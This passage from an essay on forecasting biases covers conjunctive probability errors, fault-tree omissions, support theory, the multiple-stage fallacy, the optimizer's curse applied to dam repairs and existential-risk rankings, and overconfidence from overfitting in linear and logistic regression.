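and longer chains continue in the same way. No assumption of independence is necessary. For even and odd numbers, the second factor is zero, and so is the answer. In the project with the unknown manager, the first success raises the chance that the manager is good from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance of the next success from 60% to 75%. The remaining conditional probabilities are about 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and all six multiply to the correct 26.6%.

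These numbers are easy to compute for an invented manager but hard to judge in real life. To estimate the sixth, the forecaster has to imagine having seen five successes in a row and decide what they would have learned about the world from them. A forecaster who hasn't thought of the manager will see no reason to change the original 60%, and even one who has must be willing to say 90% for a step that seemed only 60% likely on its own.

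### When people judge the whole by feel

People often judge a joint probability without multiplying, and their answers then tend to be too high. In the experiments in Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to the probability of each event in it. They overestimated the probability of conjunctive events, in which everything in the series must happen, and underestimated the probability of disjunctive events, in which at least one thing must.

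Bets on marbles drawn from a bag illustrate this pattern. If 90% of the marbles are red and you return each marble after drawing it, the chance of seven reds in a row is 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. A person who starts from 90% and adjusts down too little will prefer to bet on the marbles. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of at least one red in seven draws is 52%, slightly better than a coin toss. A person who starts from 10% and adjusts up too little will prefer to bet on the coin.

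This habit makes a plan with many steps look too likely to succeed and a machine with many parts look too unlikely to break down. Both errors are optimistic, which fits Yudkowsky's view of how people plan, but neither requires wishful thinking. The habit can also make people pessimistic. Someone who fears a disaster that requires seven separate failures will overestimate its probability, just as an inventor overestimates the chance that seven components will all work.

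Practice doesn't remove the error. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the separate events. Their estimates of the combinations became more strongly correlated with the true probabilities but were still too high. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied the task to look for an explanation. She used both repeated and unique events, some of them causally linked, and had some people answer in percentages and others in chances. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so no single correction is likely to work for every forecast.

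### Missing branches

A forecaster can list the possible causes of an outcome instead of the steps to it. Engineers do this with fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people would notice missing branches in a tree for a car that fails to start.

The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". College students saw either this tree or one of two shortened versions, each missing three of the named branches. They imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many delays came from each branch. Students with the full tree assigned 7.8% of the delays to "other". Students with a shortened tree should have added everything that belonged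 to the missing branches to that 7.8%. The experimenters later repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about fifteen years of experience.

| People | Branches missing from the tree | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match the full-tree group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
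| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics' figure for "other" was about half of what it should have been, while the students' figure for the same tree was less than a third. Slovic and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing. The groups of mechanics were small, with thirteen people seeing the full tree and sixteen the shortened one. Still, people who had repaired cars for fifteen years overlooked much of what was missing, including the ignition system, which mechanics with the full tree had blamed for a quarter of all failures.

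The shares in the table have to add up to 100%, so they can't show by themselves how often people think cars fail. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Leaving causes off a list thus tends to lower a forecaster's total estimate, even when the forecaster has no motive to lower it. But the experimenters compared the groups with each other, not with records of breakdowns. If the full-tree group overestimated how often cars fail, the shortened tree may have brought the other group closer to the truth.

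Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of a tree more important when it was shown as two branches, although adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations for the missing-branch effect in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People might fail to think of causes the tree doesn't mention, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or their answers might depend on how believable they found the story that came with the tree. Russo and Kolzow found that the failure to think of unmentioned causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about categories sometimes makes it worse. If so, warning a forecaster that the list is incomplete will help less than having someone else add to it.

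### Unpacking a cause into examples

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and

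judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Describing an outcome in more detail, called unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and adds to the outcome's support. If "an accident" has a support of 10 and "an illness" has 90, a person judges the probability that a death was accidental to be 10/100, or 10%. If "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or some other accident" raises the support for an accident to 15, the judged probability becomes 15/105, or 14.3%. Unpacking the illnesses instead would lower the judged probability of an accident.

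Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. When people judged two alternatives, the probabilities added up to about 100%, but when they judged several parts of a category separately, the probabilities of the parts added up to more than that of the whole. Physicians at Stanford University showed the effect when they judged an imaginary emergency patient. To test whether people took the listed categories as a hint about what was likely, the experimenters asked them to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The percentages for the various digits still added up to more than 100%, even though a random digit could not serve as a hint.

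*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) later challenged one part of the theory by varying the examples in the longer description. Typical examples made no difference to the estimate, and atypical ones lowered it. For instance, students judged death from "a natural cause" more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although both phrases cover the same deaths. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes a possible reason, which is that people may think about the named examples, such as asthma and flu, instead of those that would otherwise have come to mind, such as heart disease and cancer.

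This result concerns a single question that mentions some examples, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people's separate estimates for the parts of a category add up to too much. Brenner and Koehler distinguish explicit disjunctions, which list their components, from implicit ones, which don't. The effect of listing components evidently depends on which ones are listed. If Lund asks a colleague how likely the dam is to fail "from an earthquake, sabotage or anything else", she may get a lower answer than if she asked only how likely it is to fail. If she asks for a separate probability for each of thirty causes and adds them up, she should expect the total to be higher than his answer to the short question.

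### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky criticised the calculation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought the method would make almost anything look improbable, and described three ways it commonly goes wrong.

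The most important error is multiplying unconditional probabilities instead of estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already been winning for months. Yudkowsky added that forecasters who know to condition on the earlier steps still don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprising success changes people's minds much less than seeing one does.

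People also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages are unnecessary. For example, multiplying the chances that each pair of our ancestors would meet makes human existence seem almost impossible, but if those couples hadn't met, other couples would have, and people would still exist. Yudkowsky didn't think this error played a large part in Silver's forecast.

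Finally, people prefer moderate probabilities. The market's 74% meant something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that the convention would then nominate him. Yudkowsky pointed out that such numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them. But a forecaster who never goes above 99% for any step can't give a plan with a hundred independent steps more than a 37% chance of success, however reliable the steps are. One reader objected that overconfidence is much more common than excessive caution. In a long chain, though, too much caution about each step makes the forecaster overconfident, and nearly certain, that the plan will fail.

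Trump's nomination alone doesn't show that Silver's 2% was a bad forecast in 2015. A later account, *multiple stage fallacy*, accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable. It says the mistake was claiming that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only a 50% chance at each remaining one. Correcting only that claim raises the forecast to 4.6%, based on four stages at 50% and a 74% chance of passing the last two. To get a much higher figure, Silver would have had to raise his numbers for the earlier stages too.

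Yudkowsky's essay doesn't contradict the experiments on gambles, in which people overestimated the probability of a series of events, because the two concern different procedures. Bar-Hillel's subjects judged the whole series at once and stayed too close to the probability of one event. A forecaster like Silver judges each stage and multiplies the probabilities, so any excess caution compounds across the stages. As van Gelder (2016) noted in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people seem not to multiply. The stages of real undertakings usually depend on each other, so a person who discounts a plan by less than full multiplication implies will often be closer to the truth.

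Several readers disliked the word "fallacy". One said it was unclear whether the mistake is breaking an event into stages at all or doing it badly. Another recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time, and did not remember anyone finding the method inaccurate. This is only one participant's memory, but the chain rule supports the practice. Multiplying the stages' conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of the outcome if those probabilities are correct and no route to the outcome is left out.

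The dispute was sharpest over Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen at death could later be revived. He multiplied the chances of avoiding about thirty possible failures, and Yudkowsky called the result an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and some readers agreed that he had not made the errors. A reader who defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism pointed out that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that would also make most of the later failures less likely. The reader doubted that anyone could adjust thirty probabilities properly for every surprise of this kind.

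Listing possible causes can also push an estimate up. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes this point about arguments that an event will happen because it could happen in many ways. If a forecaster gives every cause at least a 1% chance, a disaster with a hundred independent causes will get at least a 63% chance, even if each cause is really one in a million and the true total is about one in ten thousand. If the causes overlap, the estimate is even further above the truth, because the forecaster counts the same cases several times.

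A sceptic about cryonics can list everything that must go right between a patient's death and revival. An enthusiast can list the ways future doctors might recover the information in a frozen brain, and point out that revival fails only if they all fail. Moderate numbers will lower the sceptic's estimate of the chance of revival and raise the enthusiast's, even if neither states a false probability or wants a particular answer. Kaufman had already reduced this problem in a later version of his model by removing the steps he thought very likely to succeed, which left fewer steps where he might enter a cautious 95% when the true probability was 99.9%.

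## Searching many options for one that works

Half of whole numbers are even and half are odd, so a forecaster who multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent will estimate that a quarter are both, when none are. The error grows if the forecaster then estimates the chance that at least one of several numbers is both. Treating each number as a separate 25% chance gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, for four numbers and 99.7% for twenty.

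If n independent options each have probability p of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Shah illustrated the misuse of this formula with a person who thinks some feature of the world has a 10% chance of being real, invents ten schemes for making AI safe that all depend on that feature, and decides the problem is solved.

If the ten schemes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But they all rest on the same assumption, so they all work or all fail together, and the chance is 10%, the same as for one scheme. Now suppose the shared assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each scheme works half the time if it is. Each scheme still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works is just under 20%, and adding more schemes cannot raise it above 20%.

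The formula can also give too low a probability. If each of the ten schemes relies on a different answer to one question, and exactly one of those answers is right, one scheme is certain to work. Such cases are less common, because schemes from one person or research field usually share assumptions. People who count schemes will therefore tend to be too hopeful, whether or not they want good news.

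### Whether a solution exists and whether a plan works

Vaniver points out that removing constraints "can't lower the volume" of possible solutions, so forgetting a constraint can only cause errors toward believing that a solution exists. If Lund forgets a real requirement, she may think an outlet is possible when nobody can build it, but she won't overlook one that would work, even if she is pessimistic about every dam.

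The probability that a randomly chosen plan works is the proportion of allowed plans that work, and removing constraints can lower it. Suppose the building rules allow ten designs for the outlet, and two of them would save the dam. An engineer who picks one at random has a 20% chance of success. If the rules change to allow a hundred designs, of which five would save the dam, more designs would work, but a random pick would have only a 5% chance of success.

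The argument also fails when Lund already has one design in mind and is unsure about the world, because the details she leaves out may rule out ways the design could fail as well as ways it could work. For example, if she forgets that the surrounding mountains limit how much rain can reach the valley, she will make the outlet look worse than it is.

Shah's method also starts from a proposed solution, so we can't use Vaniver's point about volume to predict which way Shah errs. The point would apply if Shah had considered many proposals and reported only the chance that one of them works.

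### The optimizer's curse

Searching creates a bias even when every option really exists and every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option turns out, on average, to be worse than its estimate.

An example with two options shows why. Suppose Lund compares two repairs that are equally good, and her estimate for each is either one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances. Four cases are equally likely: both estimates are too high, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. She chooses the repair with the higher estimate, so the estimate she keeps is too high in three cases and too low only when both are too low. On average it is too high by (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or half a point, although neither estimate was biased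 before she chose.

With more options, at least one is more likely to have a large error in its favour. The next table assumes that all the options have the same true value and that their errors are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve). Its unit is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures their typical size.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
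|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had published with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu on the problem, points out that the decision may be the best available on the evidence. The mistake is to believe the estimate that came with it. When all the repairs are equally good, Lund loses nothing whichever she picks, but she will promise the town more than the repair can deliver.

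If one option really is better than the others, it will often be chosen on merit, and the overestimate shrinks, though slowly. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation mistake that made the original paper understate the overestimate. It gives new figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance is one standard deviation of the errors, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. When the distance is three standard deviations, the choice is right 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07.

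Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bid usually comes from a builder who has underestimated the cost. Even if all the builders made unbiased estimates, the winner is likely to lose money.

### Why extra free parameters make it worse

Free parameters contribute to the curse by giving the forecaster more options to choose from and by making each option's estimate noisier.

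Suppose Ruiz and Lund each design a dam repair. Ruiz's design has two free parameters and Lund's has twenty. Each parameter has two possible settings, such as a steel gate or a concrete one, which are in fact equally good. The engineers estimate how many points each setting adds to the dam's safety score, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one point. For each parameter, they choose the setting with the higher estimate.

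| | Ruiz, 2 parameters | Lund, 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Possible designs | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Standard deviation of the error for any one design | 1.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Average overestimate of the chosen design, in those standard deviations | 0.80 | 2.52 |
| Average overestimate in points | 1.1 | 11.3 |

Each choice between two settings adds an average of 0.56 points to the overestimate of safety, so the overestimate grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Lund has ten times as many parameters as Ruiz and overstates her design's safety by ten times as much.

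If someone else had fixed all twenty settings before Lund made her estimates, the error in her total would have averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. That supports Shah's claim that extra free parameters don't give errors a direction by themselves. But if Lund uses her own noisy estimates to choose the settings, her errors acquire a direction even if she isn't biased towards optimism.

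### Correcting for the search

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the forecaster already knew about such options. The blogger lukeprog quotes the reasoning in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An unbiased estimate would be right on average if the same option were estimated many times, but a decision-maker already has an estimate and needs to know the average true value of the options that would produce it.

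When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value of options of this kind, τ² is the variance of their true values, and σ² is the variance of the errors. Suppose repairs of this kind add 10 points of safety on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and Lund's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 4. The fraction is then 4/(4 + 16), or one fifth. If she estimates that her best-looking repair will add 20 points, 10 above the average, she should keep a fifth of that excess and expect 12.

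The corrected figure is already the average true value of repairs with an estimate of 20, so choosing the option with the highest corrected figure introduces no further bias. The correction leaves the order of the options unchanged if all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can change which option ranks first if some are noisier than others.

A commenter on lukeprog's post gave an example with boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with its true number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is labeled 50, and its dice have only one side, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine boxes use twenty-sided dice and are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine holds 45 coins, but a person who trusts the labels will take the one marked 60.

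Someone who didn't know this could still have avoided the mistake. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so only about 5 is left for real differences between the boxes. The fraction in the formula is therefore 5/71.5, or 7%. The corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is 49.4 coins, so the box with exactly 50 is the better choice. This calculation estimates the spread of the true values from the options themselves, which is the idea behind hierarchical Bayes, one of two remedies that Rogard, Lu and their co-author studied. The other, the parametric bootstrap, uses simulated data to measure how much choosing inflates the estimate.

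The correction requires knowing the size of the errors and the range of true values, which the estimates may not show. For the boxes, the dice determine the size of the errors. A forecaster who thinks her errors are half their real size will correct too little. In the repair example, she would keep 4/(4 + 4), or half, of the excess instead of a fifth, and expect 15 points rather than 12. One of lukeprog's readers said it was not obvious which prior beliefs to use. Another warned that the corrected figures still depend on earlier judgements about value and uncertainty, and could hide old mistakes.

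### The direction depends on what one searches for

The curse makes the selected option look more extreme than it is, in whichever direction someone was searching. Suppose Lund inspects ten dams, each with a 1% chance of failure, and her honest estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the town council asks for the most dangerous dam, she will pick the one with the highest estimate, typically about 2.9%. If it asks for the safest, she will pick the one with the lowest estimate from the same list, typically about 0.34%.

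In the same way, a researcher who compares many designs for an AI system and reports on the one that looks safest will tend to overstate its safety, while one who compares many possible disasters and reports on the one that looks worst will tend to overstate the danger. Researchers who try several analyses and keep the one with the result they prefer are also searching, but the direction of their error depends on which result they prefer.

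### Are the top risks 50,000 times too high?

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), the blogger titotal applies the curse to existential risks, which are threats that could destroy humanity. A simulated researcher estimates the probability of extinction from each of 100 threats and ranks them. The estimate for the top-ranked threat is too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

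The simulation draws each threat's true probability from a power law with a minimum of one in ten million. With each tenfold increase in probability, threats at least that probable become ten times rarer. The simulation then multiplies each true probability by a random error to produce an estimate, which it caps at 100%. About two thirds of the errors are within a factor of 100, and overestimates are as likely as underestimates. In one run, the top-ranked threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

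A hand calculation nearly reproduces the headline figure. The largest of 100 normal errors averages 2.51 standard deviations, and each standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the expected overestimate is 100 to the power of 2.51, or about 100,000. The simulated figure is somewhat lower, partly because real differences between the threats slightly influence the ranking. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the number of threats and the size of the errors. With ten threats, titotal found an overestimate by a factor of about 1,000, and with a thousand threats, about a million.

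Even when the simulated researcher underestimated threats by an average factor of 1,000, the top estimate was still about ten times too high. It was too low only when the simulation combined few threats, small errors, wide real differences between threats and a strong bias towards underestimating danger.

The assumption about the true probabilities is the hardest to defend. Under this power law, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about one in a thousand. A commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model excludes truly probable threats by assumption, and that its simulated researcher never learns from evidence. Because the simulation almost rules out a 1% threat from the start, it can't be used to test whether a real estimate of 1% is wrong. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, a threat can be overestimated 50,000-fold only if its true probability is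 below one in 50,000.

titotal chose the power law because earthquakes, floods, wars and many other dangers roughly follow one, but acknowledged that this was "not a super strong argument". Those patterns compare small earthquakes with large ones, whereas the simulation compares asteroids with engineered diseases. titotal also set the minimum probability so that the simulated estimates would resemble published ones. The resemblance is therefore no evidence for the model, and a higher minimum with smaller errors would produce a similar list.

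Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought the choice of parameters fully explained the result. The true probabilities mostly fell within a hundredfold range, which he considered much too narrow, while the errors covered about eight orders of magnitude. In reply, titotal ran the model with a wider range of true probabilities and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. dan.pandori conceded that his case for smaller errors was weak.

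The table below uses a simpler calculation to show how much depends on these two choices. It assumes 100 threats, with true probabilities and errors that both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and ignores the fact that probabilities can't exceed 100%. "Typical" means one standard deviation.

| Typical error | Typical difference between true probabilities | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
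|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 2.7 (about as in titotal's model) | 80,000 |
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 100 | 3,500 |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | 13 |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 100 | 2 |

The top estimate is probably far too high if experts' errors are around a factor of 100, even when the threats differ enormously, but the curse barely matters if the errors are nearer a factor of three. titotal took the factor of 100 from surveys in which experts' answers differed by many orders of magnitude. But dan.pandori pointed out that disagreement among individuals overstates the error in their combined estimate, because independent errors partly cancel. With 25 independent experts, averaging on the logarithmic scale would reduce a typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 2.5. The experts are not independent, though. titotal argued that people who worry about the same threat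 read and recruit each other, so they may all repeat one early mistake, which averaging would not remove.

This is also titotal's answer to people who have estimated only one risk. A person who picked a threat at random would escape the curse, but people estimate the risk from AI because others have already ranked it as serious, and they may share the beliefs behind that ranking. Jack_S replied that several people had identified AI as a danger independently, often long before anyone attached numbers to it or compared it with other threats. The simulation can't settle this historical disagreement, but if Jack_S is right, AI was not singled out by comparing noisy estimates of a hundred threats, and the calculation for 100 threats does not apply to it.

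titotal argues that a threat's place at the top of a very noisy ranking is new information, which can justify lowering its estimate a thousandfold even when nothing else has been learned about the threat. Similarly, a bidder who wins an auction learns that the others thought the object was worth less. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes this kind of correction. It divided its estimate for treating children for parasitic worms by about eight because the evidence relied heavily on a single trial. titotal found no one who estimates existential risks doing anything similar.

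GiveWell can choose a sensible correction because it knows how effective health programmes usually are. Another commenter, Jim Buhler, doubted that anyone has a comparable expectation for existential risks. In Smith and Winkler's formula, that would mean nobody knows m or τ for threats to humanity. The curse is a reason to lower the top estimate in a noisy ranking, but someone who rejects titotal's power law has no agreed figure for how far to lower it.

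The correction matters most when some threats are much harder to estimate than others. titotal ran a version with 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 10, and 50 "speculative" ones, whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 100. The true probabilities came from the same distribution for both groups. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous. A commenter called MaxReith noted that the threat with the highest estimate, however inflated, is still the best one to work on if all the estimates are equally noisy, but that a well-understood threat with a lower estimate can be a better choice if they are not.

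## Fitting more coefficients to the same data

The optimizer's curse arises when a forecaster uses noisy estimates to choose between options. A forecaster who fixes a model's form in advance and then fits its coefficients to past data makes no such choice. Extra coefficients can still make her errors tend in one direction, depending on the kind of model and which error she measures.

### Linear regression

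Suppose Ruiz and Lund want to predict how far the crest of an earth dam will sink in its first ten years, and both have records of the same 100 dams. In a linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of inputs, such as the dam's height and the thickness of the clay under it, and the weights are called coefficients. The usual method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predictions and records. Ruiz fits two coefficients and Lund fits twenty. Assume that only Ruiz's two inputs matter, and that Lund's model includes them along with eighteen irrelevant ones.

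Each least-squares estimate equals the true coefficient plus a weighted sum of the noise, which is whatever made individual dams sink more or less than the true formula implies. The weights depend only on the inputs, so if the noise averages zero for every combination of inputs, the weighted sum averages zero too. The estimates are therefore unbiased for any number of coefficients the data can determine. Lund's eighteen useless coefficients won't come out at exactly zero, but they average zero over many samples.

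Her predictions do scatter more. If the noise has variance σ², and the model has p coefficients and n observations, then

average variance of the predictions = σ²p/n

When the noise is typically 10 millimetres, Ruiz's predictions for the 100 dams typically differ from the true formula by 1.4 millimetres, and Lund's by 4.5. Shah's claim holds exactly here. A critic who knows only that Lund fitted eighteen more coefficients should expect larger errors from her, but has no reason to expect her predictions to be too high or too low.

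Lund's opinion of her own accuracy does have a predictable error. Least squares fits some of the noise as well as the true pattern, so the model matches the records it was fitted to better than it will match anything else:

expected squared error on the fitted data = σ²(1 − p/n)

expected squared error on new outcomes at the same inputs = σ²(1 + p/n)

The expected squared error on new outcomes is σ² from their own noise plus σ²p/n from the scatter of the predictions. On the fitted data it is σ² minus σ²p/n, because fitting has moved the predictions towards the noise in those data.

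| Coefficients (100 observations) | Error on the fitted data | Error on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98σ² | 1.02σ² |
| 20 | 0.80σ² | 1.20σ² |
| 50 | 0.50σ² | 1.50σ² |
| 100 | 0 | 2.00σ² |

With a hundred coefficients, the model reproduces all hundred records perfectly and predicts new ones badly. With twenty coefficients, Lund will see a typical error of 8.9 millimetres on her own records and should expect 11.0 millimetres on new dams. She can correct for this by multiplying her squared error by (n + p)/(n − p), which turns 0.8σ² into 1.2σ². If she also tried several lists of inputs and kept the one that fitted best, this correction would be too small.

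### Too few coefficients

Leaving out an input that matters can bias a linear model. Suppose each extra metre of height makes a dam sink 2 millimetres more, and each extra metre of clay makes it sink 3 millimetres more. Engineers prefer to put tall dams on firm ground, so each extra metre of height goes with half a metre less clay. If Ruiz now leaves out the clay, his coefficient for height averages 2 + 3 × (−0.5), or 0.5, instead of 2. The general rule is

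bias = (effect of the omitted input) × (change in the omitted input for each unit of the included one)

The coefficient is too high if the two factors have the same sign and too low if they have opposite signs. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding records doesn't reduce it, because the formula doesn't include the number of records.

Ruiz's predictions will still be right on average for dams that follow the usual pattern. But a dam 20 metres taller than average, built on clay of average thickness, will sink 40 millimetres more than the average dam, and Ruiz will predict only 10 more. His forecast will be 30 millimetres too low, and adding a coefficient for the clay would remove the bias. Preferring models with few free parameters therefore doesn't protect a forecaster from errors in a predictable direction.

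### From amounts to probabilities

Forecasters commonly use logistic regression to predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a dam fails. A weighted sum of the inputs gives the log-odds of failure, which convert to a probability. Forecasters usually fit the weights, called coefficients, by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that give the recorded outcomes the highest probability.

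Suppose ten similar dams each have a 20% chance of failing, so the true log-odds are −1.39. If one fails, the estimated log-odds are −2.20, and if three fail, they are −0.85. Both observed failure rates are ten percentage points from the true 20%, but on the log-odds scale the low estimate is off by 0.81 and the high one by 0.54. If none fails, the estimate is minus infinity. Noise that makes an outcome look more certain moves the log-odds further than equal noise in the other direction.

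King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, traced the problem to recording outcomes as yes or no. One can picture each country as having a hidden, continuous tendency to go to war, and as going to war when that tendency crosses a threshold. When they simulated such data and fitted a model to the tendency itself, the estimates were approximately unbiased even in small samples.

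### Eight hundred coefficients and four thousand observations

A common rule of thumb is that logistic regression is safe with at least five or ten observations per coefficient. Sur and Candès (2018) tested this rule in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, using 4,000 simulated observations and 800 coefficients. The true log-odds had a variance of 5 across observations, which put about 95% of the true probabilities between 1.1% and 98.9%. The model had the correct form, and the inputs were independent of each other.

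With five observations per coefficient, the estimated coefficients clustered around 1.499 times their true values. Positive coefficients came out too high and negative ones too low, so effects typically looked about 50% larger than they were. With ten observations per coefficient, the factor was 1.168. The bias disappears as the number of coefficients becomes small relative to the number of observations.

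Multiplying the coefficients by 1.499 also multiplies the log-odds by 1.499. The table shows the effect on probabilities, at the centre of the scatter.

| True probability | Predicted, 10 observations per coefficient | Predicted, 5 observations per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 27% | 22% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 0.46% | 0.10% |

Above 50% the errors go the other way, so a true 90% becomes 96.4%.

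Individual predictions scatter widely around these values. With five observations per coefficient, Sur and Candès's formulas imply that when the true probability is 10%, about two thirds of predictions fall between 0.4% and 24%. About 70% of all predictions for such cases are too low, but some of the others are so high that the average predicted probability is about 12%, slightly above the truth. The average predicted log-odds, however, are clearly too low.

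Someone who receives a forecast doesn't know the true probability, so they need to know how often events with that forecast happen. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) give a formula for this in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. Applied to Sur and Candès's simulation, the formula shows that the predictions are far too confident. Events with a predicted probability of 10% happen about 31% of the time, and those with a predicted probability of 1% happen about 15% of the time.

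The usual software understates how much the estimates vary. In a similar simulation, the estimates of coefficients whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the textbook formula gave 2.66. A test that should wrongly report an effect 5% of the time did so 10.8% of the time. For linear models, by contrast, earlier work cited by Sur and Candès found that estimates stayed unbiased when the number of coefficients was comparable to the number of observations, although their variance grew.

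### Why the predictions become extreme

With enough inputs, some combination of them will separate the failed dams from the surviving ones more cleanly than the true risks do. For example, three of the failed dams may all happen to have a northern site, an odd number of gates and a chief engineer over fifty. Maximum likelihood uses such coincidences, which make failure look more predictable than it is, and so it produces large coefficients.

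In the extreme case, a combination of inputs perfectly separates the failures from the survivals. Doubling all the coefficients then always improves the fit, so no finite set of coefficients fits best, and the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Even if the outcomes are coin tosses and the inputs are random noise, perfect separation becomes nearly certain in large samples once there is more than one coefficient for every two observations. Sur and Candès's simulation shows a milder form of the same problem.

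However, the model can't make every fitted probability too low if it has an intercept, a constant added to the log-odds of every case. If the average fitted probability differed from the observed frequency, adjusting the intercept would improve the fit, so the two are equal at the best fit. Suppose 100 dams each have a 10% chance of failing, and ten do fail. A model with many irrelevant inputs might give 3% to ninety of the dams and 73% to the other ten, which still averages 10%.

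An insurer who covers all hundred dams could use the total without much harm, but a town below one of them could be misled, because the estimate for its dam is probably too low and, if not, far too high.

### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Bai and colleagues show that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has the correct form and far more observations than coefficients. Having more parameters than data, which researchers often blame for overconfidence, is therefore not the only cause. The gap between predicted probability and actual frequency is roughly proportional to the ratio of coefficients to observations (p/n), so doubling the data roughly halves it. In their simulations with 100 coefficients, the predictions were overconfident with both 400 and 10,000 observations.

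They prove this for models in which the number of coefficients grows along with the data. In classical theory, which holds the number of coefficients fixed as the data grow, the gap is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The two results are compatible because, with p coefficients and n observations, the gap has a random part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and a systematic part of about p/n. With five coefficients and 10,000 observations, p/n is 0.0005 and 1/√n is 0.01, so chance will usually determine the direction. With 1,000 coefficients, p/n is 0.1, and the systematic part will usually be larger. These figures leave out the constants that multiply each part, but they show why the direction becomes more predictable as coefficients are added.

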